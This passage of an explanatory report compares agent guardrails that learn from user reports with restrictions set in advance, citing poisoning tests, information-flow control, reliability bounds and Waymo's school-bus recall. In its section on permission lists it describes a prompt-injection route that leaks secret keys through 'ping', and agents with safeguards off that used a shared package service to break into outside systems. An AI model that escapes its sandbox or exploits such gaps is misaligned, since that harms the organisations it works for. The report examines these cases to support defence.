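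The matched example comes from Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026). In *Membrane*, they describe a guardrail that stores each description of what to block with a description of similar requests to allow. They tested it with up to 20% of its feedback poisoned. Poisoning meant to make it accept harmful requests raised the success rate of attacks only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while poisoning meant to make it refuse harmless requests raised the false-block rate from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write directly into the guardrail's memory raised the false-block rate to 32.1%, but giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight brought it back to 10.8%.

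In these tests, hostile feedback was much more effective at making a guardrail too strict than too lenient. Excessive strictness is the safer error, but a company may switch off a guardrail that stops its agent from sending payslips to anyone.

An evidence threshold also counts reports regardless of how many people sent them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could change how a feedback-trained model answers everyone. The model adopted false claims and insecure coding habits after a few hundred interactions, with no noticeable loss of general ability. Their experiments tested model training, but a guardrail that needs five supports may be easier to sway, since neither LiSA nor VEPA requires the supports to come from different people. Limiting how much any one source can contribute, as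 Uber does, would be a simple addition.

### The cost of waiting

The harm continues while evidence accumulates. Suppose the office agent emails a salary file to the wrong colleague once a week, one in three of these emails is reported, and no unrelated reports are counted. A LiSA rule with a threshold of five supports would take effect after about 15 leaks. A VEPA rule would need 13 reports, or about 39 leaks, if these reports were its only feedback.

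Labelling a thousand harmless emails would quickly expose a rule that is too broad, but it wouldn't help confirm a correct one. A well-drawn rule against misdirected salary files covers only misdirected salary files, so only those can support it. In LiSA, an inactive broad rule gains support only when new reports lead to a similar rule and LiSA merges the two, so the guardrail has to fail again first. The rarer a violation is, the longer the gap in protection lasts, however serious the violation.

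This problem is largely hidden in the benchmarks. In VEPA's tests, the guardrail should have refused about half of all events, so evidence for blocking accumulated much faster than it would in an office. VEPA also received the right verdict for a random half of all events, including those it had judged correctly, which resembles an audit more than a stream of complaints. When verdicts covered only 5% of events, VEPA's final score fell from 0.86 to 0.79 and LiSA's from 0.80 to 0.74. These losses are modest, but a random 5% is still a more representative sample than the cases users happen to notice.

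In LiSA's own simulation, the guardrail learned only from its mistakes, as it would from complaints. The simulation has the opposite fault, though, because it reported every mistake, whereas real users miss many. Both teams also used prepared cases, so no user or attacker changed their behavior in response to a new rule.

Kim and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold to the quality of the feedback and how harmful each kind of error is. LiSA can use one threshold for rules that block and another for rules that allow. With a blocking threshold of 0.2, the salary rule would take effect after one report, which would give it a score of 0.22. However, a rule based on one mistaken report would also take effect. The researchers did not show that separate thresholds control the balance between false allows and false blocks.

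Letting a guardrail learn without delay can increase false blocks. Choi and colleagues' guardrail can learn from each interaction immediately. On a benchmark of agent tasks, they exposed it to a kind of persuasion attack it had never seen. As the guardrail learned, the attack's success rate fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, but false blocks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

As a compromise, an inactive rule could send matching emails to a person for approval. The reviewer would stop further leaks, and each decision would give the rule another labelled case. VEPA can only allow or refuse an action, although Nguyen and colleagues mention escalation as a possible extension. Approval takes time, and a vague rule could send the reviewer many harmless emails. The rule would also come too late to protect the employee whose salary file prompted the first report.

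## Restricting the system in advance instead of waiting for reports

To prevent even the first leak, many computer-security researchers start with tight limits and loosen them later. They would let an agent do only what somebody has reviewed, give it no more access than its task requires, and control where the data it reads can go. They don't rely on forbidding actions after incidents, because a list compiled that way is never finished and some harms are unacceptable even once.

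### A heavy tail of surprises

The first reason is stated most clearly in work on self-driving cars. The engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that rare events on the road form a *heavy tail*. Each is so unlikely that it probably never appears in a car's training data, but there are so many that their combined risk is substantial. Many are new combinations of ordinary things. At a stop sign on a fixed pole, a car should stop, let any pedestrian cross and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign around. The training data surely include poles, people and stop signs, but the right behavior depends on how they are combined.

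Whether engineers can fix such surprises one at a time depends on how many kinds there are. In an example from Koopman (2018), a billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times if there were 100 kinds, but only 1% of the kinds if there were 100,000. He concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make these cars safe enough. The cars would also have to recognise when a situation is new to them and stay safe anyway. Koopman adds that aviation did not become as safe as it is by waiting for crashes, and that retraining sometimes fails to fix even a known problem.

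Office work probably has a heavy tail too, because the right decision about an email depends on the combination of data, recipient and purpose. But if most leaks are misdirected personnel files, a few good patches would still prevent most of the harm.

### Permitting only what someone has reviewed

A *deny-by-default* layer blocks every action that no rule permits. A permission missing from its list causes a false block, which users report promptly, whereas a prohibition missing from a blocklist may go unnoticed. The layer therefore still learns from feedback, but its errors mostly cause delays rather than leaks. Someone has to review each report, or the layer will gradually become permissive.

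*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies this approach to AI agents. It recommends treating the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Under *least privilege*, the agent gets only the permissions that its current task needs. Under *complete mediation*, every request passes through the enforcement layer. These limits apply whether an attacker has tricked the agent or the agent has made a mistake.

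Permission lists can have gaps too. In one of the paper's eleven case studies, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it could run "ping", a seemingly harmless command that checks whether a server responds, on any address without asking. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and then ping an address containing them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

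Something similar happened when OpenAI trained and tested agents with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents ran in isolated environments but shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with one another and reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into an OpenAI research cluster. The position paper attributes this to poor implementation, since the service could make requests on the agents' behalf and complete mediation should have covered it. Narrower permissions leave fewer such routes to review, though a sceptic could reply that designers will always overlook some. As long as the rules keep their meaning, removing a permission also never reopens a gap that an earlier restriction closed.

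### Following the salary data

Least privilege alone would not have stopped the salary email. A payroll agent needs to read salary files and send messages to colleagues, and each step is harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. *Information-flow control* supplies that information by labeling data and passing the labels on to anything derived from it.

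*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system in which a label on data can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data from two sources, only people on both lists may read the result. Before an email goes out, the enforcement layer checks that every recipient is on the list for its contents.

Suppose the label on each salary file lists the employee concerned and the payroll clerk. The layer would then have blocked the first misdirected email without needing a report. It would also block an email with the salary figures pasted into the text, since the label follows the figures. But in the simplest version of this method, everything the agent writes inherits the labels of everything it has read, so the layer would block many legitimate messages as well:

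| Proposed message | Permitted readers | Right decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported salary file, to the wrong colleague | The employee and the payroll clerk | Block | Correct |
| The same figures pasted into an email, to that colleague | The employee and the payroll clerk | Block | Correct |
| The employee's own payslip, to her | The employee and the payroll clerk | Allow | Correct |
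| A second employee's payslip, to him, after the agent has read both files | Only the payroll clerk | Allow | False block |
| A project schedule, to a colleague, after the agent has read a salary file | The employee and the payroll clerk | Allow | False block |
| The department's total pay, to the finance director | Only the payroll clerk | Allow | False block |
| The salary file, to a temp covering for the payroll clerk | The employee and the payroll clerk | Allow | False block |

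Only the payroll clerk is allowed to read more than one salary file, so once the agent has read two, it can't send either employee anything. Researchers call this *label creep*. FIDES reduces it by showing the main model only a name for each restricted document. The model can attach the document without reading it, so the second payslip and the schedule would both be sent. If a task requires a summary, a separate model without tools writes it.

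The department's total would still carry the combined label, so someone would have to authorise its release, which is called *declassification*. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) limits each approval to one exact message, so approving the total for the finance director would give the agent no lasting permission. The system also works out what label an action would produce before running it. Otherwise, a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step would pass the check, because the agent would not yet have read anything confidential.

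### Missing and mistaken labels

The company's original rule failed because nobody had labeled the salary file as confidential, and information-flow control depends even more on such labels. Some labels are easy to obtain. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, and a company could similarly copy the access list of its payroll folder. But if someone saves a salary table in a shared folder, the copied label will permit everyone to read it.

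Systems differ in how they treat data without a label. Kravchenko and colleagues treat it as unknown and block it at the point of sending unless a trusted program can supply a label. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to agents that use a web browser, and treats unlabelled content on trusted websites as public. This saves website owners a lot of labelling, but an unlabelled medical certificate could then be sent to anyone.

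SPIDES might miss the salary email even with a correct label. Its labels list websites, not individual people, so it can't tell apart two colleagues who use the same webmail site. It also lets confidential data go anywhere as long as no untrusted text has influenced the agent, because no attacker can then have caused the disclosure. This rule makes sense as a defence against attackers, but nobody attacked the payroll agent. A company worried about ordinary mistakes would have to check the recipients of every message.

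### The cost in unfinished tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how much restriction limits agents' ability to complete tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
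| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, and none succeeded when the rules were enforced. The rules were meant to stop some of the unfinished tasks, such as banking tasks in which the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions. Others went unfinished because GPT-4o mishandled the hidden documents. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. FIDES hid untrusted data but not confidential data in these tests, so they don't show how well hiding would work for payslips.

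Restricting the system in advance now seems to reduce task completion less than it once did. With five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of 56 ordinary browser tasks and blocked every attack. With two of the five, it completed more tasks than an unrestricted agent. For Opus 5.5, this was partly because hiding confidential attachments prevented some refusals by the provider's safety filters. Kravchenko and colleagues report completion rates of 64.2% to 91% on their tests, with no successful attack in 1,320 guarded runs.

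Agents can also learn to work within the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents that plan with the rules in mind complete more tasks, with less human oversight, than agents unaware of the same rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL, a system similar to FIDES, will cost less as models get better at planning and writing code.

Label creep will probably remain a problem, however. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of up to 20 steps divided among several agents in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. More steps acquired restrictive labels unnecessarily as tasks got longer. When four of the 20 steps introduced sensitive data, routing messages through a central coordinator instead of connecting agents directly raised the share of restricted steps by about five percentage points.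 Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped, as did using more agents, but no arrangement solved the problem. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification.

### When people approve everything

Declassification often means asking a person. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and Zverev and colleagues assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request, but real users are less reliable. Anthropic reported in its engineering post on Claude Code that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97%. These figures don't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to read some requests.

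The experiment with paid testers provides better evidence of *approval fatigue*. When one dangerous command appeared among routine prompts, testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Users also remove restrictions themselves. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules permitting shell commands, and many of these rules permitted practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts switched off.

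Supporters of restriction expect such failures, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error among the things a secure design must allow for. One remedy is to ask people less often and show them more information when asking. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends making a conclusion easier to verify instead of just asserting it. For example, a payroll manager could see whose salary a message contains and why the recipient isn't on the list.

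Koopman describes similar limits for robotaxis, which call remote assistants in situations they may not be able to handle. The car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and make the right decision. Unlike an email, a car in traffic often can't wait for an answer.

### Restricting what cannot be undone

A common compromise is to restrict the agent in advance only where mistakes are irreversible, such as revealing someone's salary to a colleague, and let the enforcement layer learn other constraints from reports. If the agent overwrites a draft, for example, someone can restore the old version and the layer gains a rule.

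In the earlier example of one leak a week, a LiSA rule would take effect after about 15 leaks. If the company considers one leak as bad as 200 delayed emails, a restriction that prevents all the leaks is better than waiting for the rule as long as it delays fewer than about 3,000 legitimate emails over those 15 weeks. The same restriction would rarely be worth the delays for misdirected project schedules, which do little harm.

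Claude Code already works broadly this way. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without further checks, because version control records the edits for the user to review. Most other actions go to a guardrail that takes the user's request into account, and Anthropic improves this guardrail as it finds failures. But Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to send them must leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand, and companies can add absolute bans of their own. Even an absolute ban works only if the guardrail detects the action, and in tests an earlier version missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out.

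In the office, the agent could draft anything and send schedules immediately, but a message containing personnel data would wait for approval unless every recipient was on the list. Reports would continue to improve the rules for everything else. The company would still have to decide which kinds of data need this protection, and it would overlook some, so it would need reports to find those too.

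## How fast reports can close the gaps in theory

Mathematicians and reliability engineers have derived limits on how many errors a learner makes, how likely the next report is to reveal something new, and how often the remaining gaps cause violations. No theorem gives a single answer for how long reports take to reveal the constraints a company overlooked, and all of these limits rest on assumptions that real offices break, sometimes with little effect and sometimes with a large one.

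### Ten errors for a thousand rules

Suppose the company has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is right, and somebody corrects the enforcement layer whenever it decides wrongly. For each proposed action, the layer takes a vote among the rules that fit every correction so far and follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules voted for the wrong decision, and the layer discards them. The right rule always survives. After M errors, at most N/2^M of the original N candidates remain, and this number can't fall below one, so:

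M ≤ log₂ N

With 1,024 candidate rules, the layer makes at most ten errors. If it followed an arbitrary surviving rule instead of taking a vote, each error might eliminate only that rule, and it could make 1,023 errors.

No method can guarantee fewer than ten errors for every list of this size. Suppose the 1,024 rules are all the ways of allowing or blocking salary files for ten departments. The layer can't use the answer for one department to predict the answer for another, so an adversary who decides which answers are correct can make it wrong on the first request from each of the ten. The lecture notes *Online Learning, Mistake Bounds, Perceptron Algorithm* prove this for any set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. A learner that guesses at random will still get half of them wrong on average.

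The bound counts a leaked salary file and a delayed payslip as equal errors. A more cautious layer could block an action whenever any surviving rule would block it. It would never leak anything, because the right rule is among the survivors, but it might block 1,023 legitimate actions before eliminating all the wrong rules.

These guarantees fail if the right rule isn't on the list. With four candidate rules for the salary report, the guarantee would allow two errors. But the medical certificate contradicts the rule about salary files, and the payroll clerk's copy contradicts the other three, so two corrections leave the layer with no rule.

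One mistaken correction can also eliminate the right rule permanently. To avoid this, the layer can instead halve a rule's vote each time the rule is wrong. Whenever the layer makes an error, at least half of the total vote was wrong, so halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. If each of N candidate rules starts with one vote and the best rule conflicts with m corrections, that rule still has a vote of 1/2^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. The layer therefore makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ N) errors. With five mistaken corrections and 1,024 candidates, the limit is 36 errors.

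### Correcting an agent that surprises people

A list of rules poorly represents concerns that vary by degree, such as how sensitive a document is. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that performs a series of tasks for one person. The agent knows the goal of each task, such as parking a car, but not how much weight she gives to concerns that apply to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. If its plan is worse than her best plan by more than a tolerance ε, she is surprised and demonstrates what she would have done.

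The weights on d features are a point in d-dimensional space. The agent keeps a region that must contain this point and plans as if the point were at the region's centre. After a surprise, the agent knows that her plan is better under the true weights but not under the central ones. It can therefore rule out everything on one side of a cut through the centre. It encloses the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid, which becomes the new region. With ten features, each surprise shrinks the volume by at least 4.4%. The cuts never remove points very close to the true weights, so the volume can't shrink forever, and this limits the number of surprises:

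surprises ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

For ten features, weights between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 surprises, or 20 years at one a week. The bound is pessimistic because it covers any sequence of tasks, including one designed to confuse the agent. Still, Amin and colleagues prove that the number of surprises needed in the worst case is at least proportional to d ln(1/ε).

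Learning is much faster if the agent chooses the tasks. It can then run a binary search on all ten weights at once, halving the range of each with every demonstration. Four tasks are enough to estimate every weight to within 0.1. Qiu and colleagues' learner gained the same advantage by choosing which demonstrations to request.

The formula also assumes that the person demonstrates her complete behavior for the task. If she shows only one course of action, starting from where the agent went wrong, it may be unrepresentative, so the agent has to pool many errors before each cut. Halving the tolerance then roughly quadruples the bound.

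More recent work limits the total harm instead of the number of surprises. In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) study an agent that sees what the person chose but not how bad its own choice was. They prove that the agent's total shortfall stays below 13√d however long it runs, where d is the number of features, and that no method can improve on growth proportional to √d. With ten features the limit is about 41, when a single choice can fall short by at most 2. The person's choice doesn't have to be the best one, as long as she likes it at least as much as the agent's.

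Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, had reached the same rate a month earlier with a much slower algorithm. He notes that such a bound does not guarantee a finite number of suboptimal choices, and indeed an agent could keep making ever smaller mistakes. But if every leak costs at least 0.1, a total of 41 allows at most about 411 leaks. (The scale differs from that of Amin and colleagues, so this figure isn't comparable with 1,065.)

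In this line of work, a missing constraint is a cost that a large enough benefit can outweigh. An enforcement layer that learned such costs would still need a threshold for blocking.

### The chance that the next report is new

A limit on errors gives no indication of when they will happen, since the last few may wait years for the right occasion. A company can instead estimate how much its reports have yet to reveal. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to do this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

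chance that the next report is of a new kind ≈ kinds reported exactly once / number of reports

If a company has received 40 reports and 15 kinds of violation have come up only once, the estimated chance that the next report describes a new kind is 15/40, or 37.5%. Each of those 15 reports would have been new even if it had arrived last, because none of the other 39 describes the same kind of violation. If reports come independently from a stable mix, any of the 40 was equally likely to arrive last, so the last report had a 15/40 chance of being new, and the next should have about the same chance.

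Forty reports are too few for a precise figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate from n reports is off by no more than 1/n + 2.42√(ln 80 / n). For 40 reports, this limit is 83 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Guaranteeing an error below ten points would take about 2,600 reports. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the guaranteed limit, but 37.5% is still only a rough estimate.

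The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. If every leaked file is its own kind, the next report is certain to be new, but if all privacy violations are one kind, a new report is very rare. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests one definition that suits an enforcement layer well, which is that a failure is new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it.

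Engineers who check the estimate every morning and stop testing on the first good day will sometimes stop because of luck. Li and colleagues also address this problem, by imagining a gambler who bets, session by session, that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a threshold, say 10%. In the simplest version, her money grows by 10% after a session with nothing new and shrinks by 90% after a session with a new kind of failure. If the true chance is 10% or more, the odds don't favor her, and the probability that her money ever reaches 20 times its starting amount is at most 5%. Engineers can therefore stop testing when it reaches that amount, which takes at least 32 sessions. The full method averages over gamblers who stake different amounts and start at different times.

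Li and colleagues tried this on records of real coding-agent sessions with 538 kinds of failure. At first, about 15% of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this figure had fallen below 10%. A variant that lets a cheap, imperfect labeller handle most sessions needed trusted labels for only 896 sessions, but it used 8,943 sessions in total.

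The method treats a new kind of failure the same way whether it is a trivial formatting error or the loss of a customer database. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if a failure too rare to appear in the sample could be arbitrarily severe.

### Fifty omitted constraints over a thousand days

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives a result from reliability engineering that does involve time. It considers software with N faults, each causing failures at its own constant but unknown rate. It assumes that engineers find and correct a fault the first time it causes a failure, and that the correction doesn't affect the other faults. For an enforcement layer, the faults are omitted constraints and the failures are violations.

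A constraint that the agent violates λ times a day on average is still missing after t days with probability e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the violation rate on day t is therefore:

λe^(−λt)

If λ is large, somebody has almost certainly reported the problem already. If λ is small, the constraint is probably still missing but rarely matters. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero shows that the worst value is λ = 1/t, which contributes 1/(et). With N omitted constraints, the expected violation rate is at most:

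N / (et)

For 50 omitted constraints and 1,000 days, this is 0.0184 violations a day, or one every 54 days. The table shows how much a constraint contributes at that point, depending on its rate.

| Average time between violations | Chance that the constraint is still missing | Violations expected over the next 1,000 days if nobody fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 days | 37% | 0.37 |
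| 10,000 days | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100,000 days | 99% | 0.01 |

Doubling the time to 2,000 days only halves the bound, to one violation every 109 days. By then, most of the constraints that were worst on day 1,000 have been reported, but the worst case now consists of constraints that the agent violates once every 2,000 days each, and these take twice as long to be reported. To guarantee no more than one violation every 1,000 days, the company would have to wait about 50 years.

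The bound assumes that all 50 constraints have the worst possible rate at the moment of interest. If their rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true figure is about four times better, or one violation every 230 days. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, a later paper by the same researchers, derives a less pessimistic bound by assuming a realistic spread of rates.

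The bigger difficulty is that N, the number of faults, is unknown. Koopman's heavy tail corresponds to a very large N, with each fault very rare. Bishop and Bloomfield note that in the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, correcting them never reduces the failure rate.

### Relaxing the assumptions

A delay before each fix has little effect in the long run. If patches take 30 days, a constraint is still missing on day 1,000 only if no violation occurred by day 970. The bound becomes N/(e(t − 30)), or one violation every 53 days at day 1,000. The delay matters more early on, when an agent that violates a missing constraint every day would cause about 30 more leaks before the patch arrived.

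Failed fixes matter more. If half of all patches leave the gap open, each gap needs two reports on average, and the bound doubles to one violation every 27 days. Bishop and Bloomfield reach the same kind of result for faults that engineers can't diagnose until they have seen several failures.

A patch can also open a new gap, whose age is counted from the day of the patch. If a patch opens one on day 900, the new gap can contribute ten times as much on day 1,000 as any of the original ones. By day 2,000, it can contribute less than twice as much. In an experiment with 31 faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound predicted. Only one was far shorter, because of a faulty correction, and it had little effect on later reliability.

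Unreported violations have a similar effect to failed fixes but are harder to notice. If users report one violation in three, the bound on violations triples to one every 18 days, but the bound on reports stays at one every 54 days. The company's records could therefore look the same as if users had reported everything. If nobody ever reports a certain kind of violation, that gap stays open indefinitely.

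When the environment changes, the decline in violations starts over for any new gaps. Suppose the company gives its agent a new tool on day 1,000, and the tool brings ten more omitted constraints. On day 1,100, these ten could cause a violation every 27 days, while the original 50 could cause one only every 60 days. If such changes add one gap a month, and every gap causes at least one violation before somebody closes it, the long-run rate can't fall below about one violation a month.

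The constant rates no longer apply when an adversary is looking for gaps. In an afternoon, they may find a gap that ordinary work would expose once in 30 years. A limit on the number of errors still holds, because it applies to any sequence of cases. If engineers close each gap after one attack, 50 gaps allow at most 50 successful attacks. But all 50 could happen in a week, and quiet data theft may go unreported.

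The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzers, which test software by generating large numbers of inputs. The estimate worked reasonably well over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, even though the fuzzer adapted its search to what it had found. But according to a 2021 paper at the software-engineering conference ESEC/FSE, the risk remaining after such an adaptive search can't be estimated directly. A company that counts only its employees' complaints knows even less about what an attacker would find.

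A larger fleet helps individual customers but not necessarily the company. In the formula, t is total usage, so 100 agents that share their patches accumulate 100,000 agent-days in 1,000 days. Each agent then causes at most one violation in about 5,400 days, but the fleet as a whole can still cause one every 54 days, as often as a single agent could after running alone for the same 1,000 days. A delay also does more harm in a larger fleet, because 100 agents repeat the violation until the patch arrives. A larger fleet doesn't help with local rules, since a report from one office doesn't show who may read salary files in another. Bishop and Bloomfield found that failures in one generation of telephone exchanges became more frequent after extensive use, apparently because engineers were installing the equipment at new sites with different settings and patterns of use.

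### What to measure

To see which of these conditions applies, a company would have to record usage as well as reports, since a month with few reports may only mean that the agent did less work. It can then compare the number of violations each time total usage doubles, for instance in days 100 to 200, 200 to 400 and 400 to 800. If the violation rate falls in proportion to 1/t, these counts are equal. If the counts double, the rate isn't falling. *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* describes two standard models for such data, Duane and AMSAA.

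Other measurements help to explain a disappointing trend:

| Measurement | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that an existing patch should have prevented | Many | Patches are slow or don't work |
| Share of reports whose kind has come up only once | Stays high | There is a heavy tail, or the definition of a kind is too narrow |
| Share of violations found in a random audit that users had already reported | Low | The company's records understate the problem |
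| Reports after a new tool, model or customer arrives | Rise each time and don't subside before the next change | Changes add gaps as fast as reports close them |
| Reports of deliberate attacks, counted separately | Come in bursts of new kinds | Somebody is searching, so past rates are no guide |

Two independent audits can also give an estimate of N. If one finds 20 gaps, the other finds 25, and 10 are on both lists, the second audit caught half of what the first one found, so it probably caught about half of all the gaps. That suggests a total of 50. The estimate will be too low if both audits tend to miss the same obscure gaps.

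A situation the agent has met only once or twice may be almost as risky as one it has never met. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good-Turing estimate to situations with too few examples to be reliable, and relates it to when a system should abstain. An enforcement layer could use the same count to decide which actions to send to a person.

The random audit is probably the most useful of these measurements, because every figure based on reports depends on how many violations people notice. But it takes a lot of work when violations are rare. If one email in 10,000 breaks a missing rule, an auditor would have to read about 30,000 emails to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

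## How fast patches have worked in the field

Few operators publish both when their system first did something wrong and when the patch arrived. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has to publish both because when it finds a safety defect, it must file a recall that includes a chronology with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software remotely, so a recall consists of new software or new limits on where and when the cars may drive, with no workshop visit.

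The driving rules in these cars are part of the driving software, so most patches changed that software rather than a separate enforcement layer. The limits on roads and weather are closer to such a layer, since Waymo imposes them through maps and operational controls. The loop from report to patch is the same either way, and the filings provide three measures of speed: the time until the operator restricts the system, until the system has a precise rule, and until the violations stop.

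### Fifty-six days to a fix

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had this rule, along with a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature did not interfere with stopping for school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on while children were still getting off.

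So Waymo had included the constraint but had failed to ensure that the duty to stay stopped always took priority, the same kind of omission as in Singapore's driving rules.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation followed about a week later:

| Date | Days since the first known event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | 0 | A car slows to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then passes it with the stop arm still out |
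| 17 October | 25 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | 38 | Waymo's safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 November | 44 | The first cars receive the fix |
| 17 November | 56 | Every affected car has the fix |
| 10 December | 79 | Waymo files the recall |

Finding the cause and writing the fix took most of the 56 days. Once the committee had approved the fix, the first cars received it within six days and the last within 18.

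The defect's starting date is uncertain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases involving the city's school buses since May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Either the earliest cases had a different cause or the defect is older than the filing suggests. Counting from May, the fix took about six months.

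NHTSA learned of the problem from a news report about a single car in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, officials noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had very likely happened before. They were right, as the reported incident was one of several violations.

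### Austin keeps counting

The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), has cameras on its buses, which makes it an unusually good source of reports. Its lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November 2025, three days after the last car received the fix. Their letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

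Five of the 19 came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. The rollout began that day, so some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet. An incomplete rollout doesn't explain the later cases. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported a twentieth citation on 1 December, and Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January.

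The fix probably still helped. There were four new incidents in the nine weeks after the letter, or about 0.4 a week. If three of those weeks were school holidays, the rate was about 0.7 per school week, less than half the old rate. At the old rate, six school weeks would have brought about nine incidents, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about one in 18.

One of the four shows how a violation can still happen after a patch that works. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody in it stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car then prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The assistant, who was in Michigan,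 answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

The November fix had stopped the car from ranking courtesy to the bus above the duty to wait, but it couldn't prevent an error when a human assistant told the car that the duty did not apply. The car had been waiting correctly, and it passed the bus because of the assistant's wrong answer. Five human drivers also wrongly passed the bus that morning.

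### The restriction that Waymo refused

Austin's lawyers had asked for a scope restriction. They wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. The restriction would have covered just over eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and cost Waymo a good deal of business. It would also have prevented the January incident, which happened at 7:55 a.m.

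Waymo declined to suspend service, saying when it announced the recall that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It has also pointed out that none of these violations led to a collision and that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. That is a reasonable argument against taking the cars off the road altogether. But the injury record covers all kinds of driving, and a fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still handle school buses badly.

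### What a majority of incidents proves

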